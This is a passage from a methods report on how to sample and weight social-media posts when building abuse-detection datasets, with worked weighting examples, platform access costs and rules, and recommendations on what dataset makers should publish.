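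But taking equal numbers of posts from each source doesn't guarantee that a detector will ignore the source. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 posts from each of two forums, and 60% of the posts from one and 10% from the other are abusive. A program that labels everything from the first forum abusive and everything from the second harmless is right 75% of the time without using the text. Researchers can prevent this by setting quotas for each class within each source. They then have to discard posts or search for more abusive ones in the forum with less abuse, and searching brings back the skew of the search method.

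Quotas also make a dataset less like real traffic. Giving a forum with a thousand members the same share as one with a million is reasonable for training, but a detector's average score on such a dataset isn't the score it would get on a real platform. Quotas can't correct for forums left out of the dataset, such as the 57 subreddits that Kirk and colleagues dropped.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

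If researchers know each post's chance of selection, *s*, they can correct for over-collection by weighting the post by 1/*s*. A post that had a 1 in 10 chance then counts as 10 posts, and one that had a 1 in 100 chance counts as 100.

Suppose a forum has 100,000 posts, and 10,000 of them contain a word from a list of insults. Researchers label 1,000 of those 10,000 posts and 900 of the other 90,000.

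| Posts | In the forum | Labelled | *s* | Weight | Abusive among labelled | Weighted abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a listed word | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 10 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Without one | 90,000 | 900 | 0.01 | 100 | 18 | 1,800 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,900 | | | 318 | 4,800 |

In the unweighted sample, 318 of 1,900 posts are abusive, or 16.7%, but the weighted estimate is 4,800 of 100,000, or 4.8%. Weighting also raises the share of abusive posts without a listed word from 6% to 38%, so a detector that relied on the list would score far worse with weights.

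Now suppose the researchers had labelled only posts with a listed word. Every labelled post would have a weight of 10, and the weighted total would be 3,000 abusive posts, leaving out the 1,800 without a listed word. Weighting can't recover those posts, because their weight would be 1/0, which is undefined, and none of them was labelled. Raising the weights of the 1,000 labelled posts would only count abuse with a listed word more heavily. Before collecting the data, the researchers need to give posts without a listed word some chance of being labelled, however small.

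Estimates are uncertain when posts had only a small chance of being sampled. The 1,800 comes from 18 posts, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,100 to 2,800. Weights of 100 also cause problems in training. A detector may memorise those 18 posts, and the weights make abuse rare again, which is the problem the researchers' search was meant to solve. Weighting is therefore more useful for measuring prevalence and scoring detectors than for training them.

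The Tigrinya dataset shows the size of the correction in practice. Gaim and colleagues drew their random control group from the comments left over after the selection by word, so its 14.3% abusive share stands for nearly all of the 4.1 million comments they gathered. The 15,000 selected comments, 65.2% abusive, stand only for themselves:

(15,000 × 0.652 + 4,085,000 × 0.143) ÷ 4,100,000 = 14.5%

The unweighted dataset is 56% abusive. The calculation assumes that the comments the team labelled are typical of those it chose. The 4.1 million also includes comments in other languages, which the team filtered out. However, the calculation would give 15.1% for a pool of one million.

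Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021), in *ConvAbuse*, avoided zeros in another way. They sorted people's conversations with chatbots into six groups by the share of sentences that contained a listed term, starting at 0%, and drew messages at random from each group. In the two systems they sampled this way, 27% and 21% of the labels were abusive, compared with 6.7% in a third system where they labelled everything. Part of that gap comes from the chatbots' different purposes and personas.

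When a post can enter a dataset by several routes, its chance of selection combines the chances for each route. If a word search would pick it with a chance of 0.10 and a separate random draw with a chance of 0.01, then *s* = 1 − (0.90 × 0.99) = 0.109. To calculate this, researchers need to record every route by which a post could have entered, not just the one by which it did. In the SemEval dataset, three of the six techniques depend on Perspective's scores, and those three supplied 7,000 of the 10,000 entries from each platform. Anyone who wants to work out the selection chances will need to save the scores before Perspective shuts down at the end of 2026.

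Researchers can't weight hand-picked accounts or pages, because nobody knows what chance each one had of being chosen. They can still weight the sampled posts to represent everything posted on the chosen pages.

### What researchers can still collect

Several of the datasets in this report would be hard to build today. X withdrew free research access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, its widely used transparency tool, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Before X's change, Muhammad and colleagues could download up to 10 million tweets a month for free.

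X now charges developers half a cent for each post read and one cent for each user profile. As Duong (2026) reports in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, developers previously chose between flat rates of $200 and $5,000. X caps pay-per-use plans at 3 million posts a month, which would cost $15,000. The table applies these terms to projects of different sizes and assumes the researchers could retrieve the posts.

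| Project | Posts to read | Cost | Time at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 accounts, 3,200 posts each | 320,000 | $1,600 | Under a month |
| 1,000 hateful posts from a random sample | 345,000 | $1,725 | Under a month |
| 1,000 hateful posts with a geotag, found by reading random posts | 14.9 million | $74,500 | 5 months |
| A collection as large as the one behind *NaijaHate* | 2.2 billion | $11 million | 61 years |

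User-based sampling and collecting replies to chosen accounts remain affordable, and even a random sample would cost far less to download than to label. The price affects location-based sampling most. If X's search can be limited to posts with a place tag, the 14.9 million drops to 345,000, but the sample still contains only people who tag their posts.

X's rules may matter more than its prices. X's *Developer Agreement* page lists training any machine-learning model on X data as prohibited, except for X's own Grok. A narrower ban, in place since June 2025, covers using X content to train "a foundation or frontier model" (Vidonne, 2025, *X ban using its content or API to fine-tune or train*), which would not seem to include a small abuse detector. Researchers should get a written answer from X about whether their use is allowed before they start.

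The same page prohibits scraping, profiling or monitoring users without consent, and inferring sensitive attributes such as politics or religion. On a strict reading, this could block user-based sampling of suspected extremists, and perhaps the estimates of users' race that some tests of dialect bias depend on. X's *Privacy and control are essential* adds that location data has extra restrictions. X's *restricted use cases* does favour academics by letting them share an unlimited number of post identifiers for non-commercial research.

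The closure of CrowdTangle mainly hurts page-based sampling on Facebook, where researchers used it to follow public pages. Reddit began charging for heavy use of its interface in 2023, which made collecting whole communities more expensive.

European law may reopen some of this access. The Digital Services Act sets extra duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including giving researchers access to data (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In August 2026, the European Commission announced that it had designated Reddit as one of these platforms, and that Reddit had until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

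*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by Ireland's media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, which handles most of the large platforms, explains the two routes to data under Article 40 of the Act. Under Article 40(12), researchers ask the platform directly for public data, such as a library of public posts. Under Article 40(4), a national regulator vets the researchers and then requests data that isn't public. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. Both routes are only for studying systemic risks in the EU.

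The vetted route could fill gaps that no other method can. Platforms hold posts that they or page owners have removed, and may know the location of users who don't share it. With such data, researchers could sample these posts and users too. But Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports from a keynote by the social scientist Katrin Weller that regulators had approved no such request by mid-September 2026. Many applications for public data had also failed or were pending, and researchers must apply separately for each platform.

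| Change | User-based sampling | Page-based sampling | Location-based sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's price per post | Affordable for a few hundred accounts | Affordable for replies to chosen accounts | Expensive unless search can filter by place |
| X's rules on profiling and location | May block lists of suspected abusers | Little effect | Extra conditions |
| Closure of CrowdTangle | Harder to follow public figures on Facebook | Harder to choose and follow pages | Little effect |
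| Reddit's new duties from January 2027 | May help | Helps most, if Reddit grants requests | Little help, as few posts state a place |
| Article 40(12), public data | Helps | Helps | Helps only where the location is public |
| Article 40(4), non-public data | Could add suspended accounts | Could add deleted comments | Could add undisclosed locations |

The Act is little help to a team studying abuse in Kenya, which is outside the EU, or on a small forum such as Stormfront, which is far below the size threshold.

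### Written and generated examples

Researchers can avoid sampling from platforms by writing abusive posts themselves or having a language model generate them. Wang and colleagues count ten datasets made in-house this way. Invented posts expose no real author, and researchers can balance the targets of abuse exactly or write pairs of posts that differ by one word. Gaim and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-generated examples improved the detection of offensive Korean.

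It is harder to measure what invented examples miss, and the evidence is indirect. Before *ConvAbuse*, one detector of abuse towards chatbots had been trained partly on hostile messages that crowdworkers wrote on request. For *ConvAbuse*, Cercas Curry and colleagues collected real conversations, in which 92% of the abuse was aimed at the chatbot itself, about 40% was sexual harassment, 12% mocked the chatbot's intelligence and under 5% was racist. They compared these conversations with social media datasets, not with the crowdworkers' messages, but someone inventing examples from a general idea of online abuse would be unlikely to arrive at those proportions. Writers would probably also omit insults they have never heard, as well as the misspellings and half-finished arguments common in real threads.

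Invented posts aren't drawn from any population, so weighting can't make them representative. They are best for filling a known gap, such as harmless uses of a slur that appears only in the dataset's abusive posts. To find out what invented posts miss, researchers could train one detector on them and another on collected posts, with the same guidelines and share of abuse, and compare the abuse each detector misses in a random sample.

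### What to publish, and which sources suit which purpose

Vidgen and Derczynski recommend that dataset makers write data statements, which are structured accounts of how a language dataset was made, and note earlier complaints that papers often leave out how researchers sampled the posts. The most useful facts to report are the size of the pool, the number of posts each sampling route contributed, and the share of those that were abusive. With these, others can calculate weights and check whether a post's source predicts its label.

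Dataset makers should also save a copy of the platform's terms on the day they collect. Golland, Watteler and colleagues (2026), in *From (almost) open to heavily restricted data access*, warn that platform policies change and can disappear, which makes it hard to tell later what researchers were allowed to share.

The table lists suggested sources for four common purposes. In each case the test data should be a random sample of the posts that the detector will read, or as close to one as researchers can get.

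| Purpose | Sources | Known skews | Facts to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform-wide filter | Random posts, plus posts found by any of several word searches, pages and account lists | Favours the words, topics and targets that researchers thought of | Pool size, posts and abusive share by route, posts per author in each class, dates |
| One community's moderation | A random sample of the community's own posts, including those its moderators removed | Misses deleted posts if moderators don't supply them; slang dates quickly | Moderation rules, number of removed posts, collection date, whether annotators saw the threads |
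| One country's monitoring | Posts that pass a location filter and come from any of several local searches, pages or random draws | Misses people who hide their location; includes travellers; may favour one region or variety | Location signal and the share of posts that have it, languages, where annotators come from |
| Research on extremists | Forums and accounts found through several networks, with harmless posts by the same people and by others who discuss the same subjects | A few prolific authors and well-known groups dominate; suspended accounts are missing | How researchers found the accounts, posts per author in each class, suspensions before collection |
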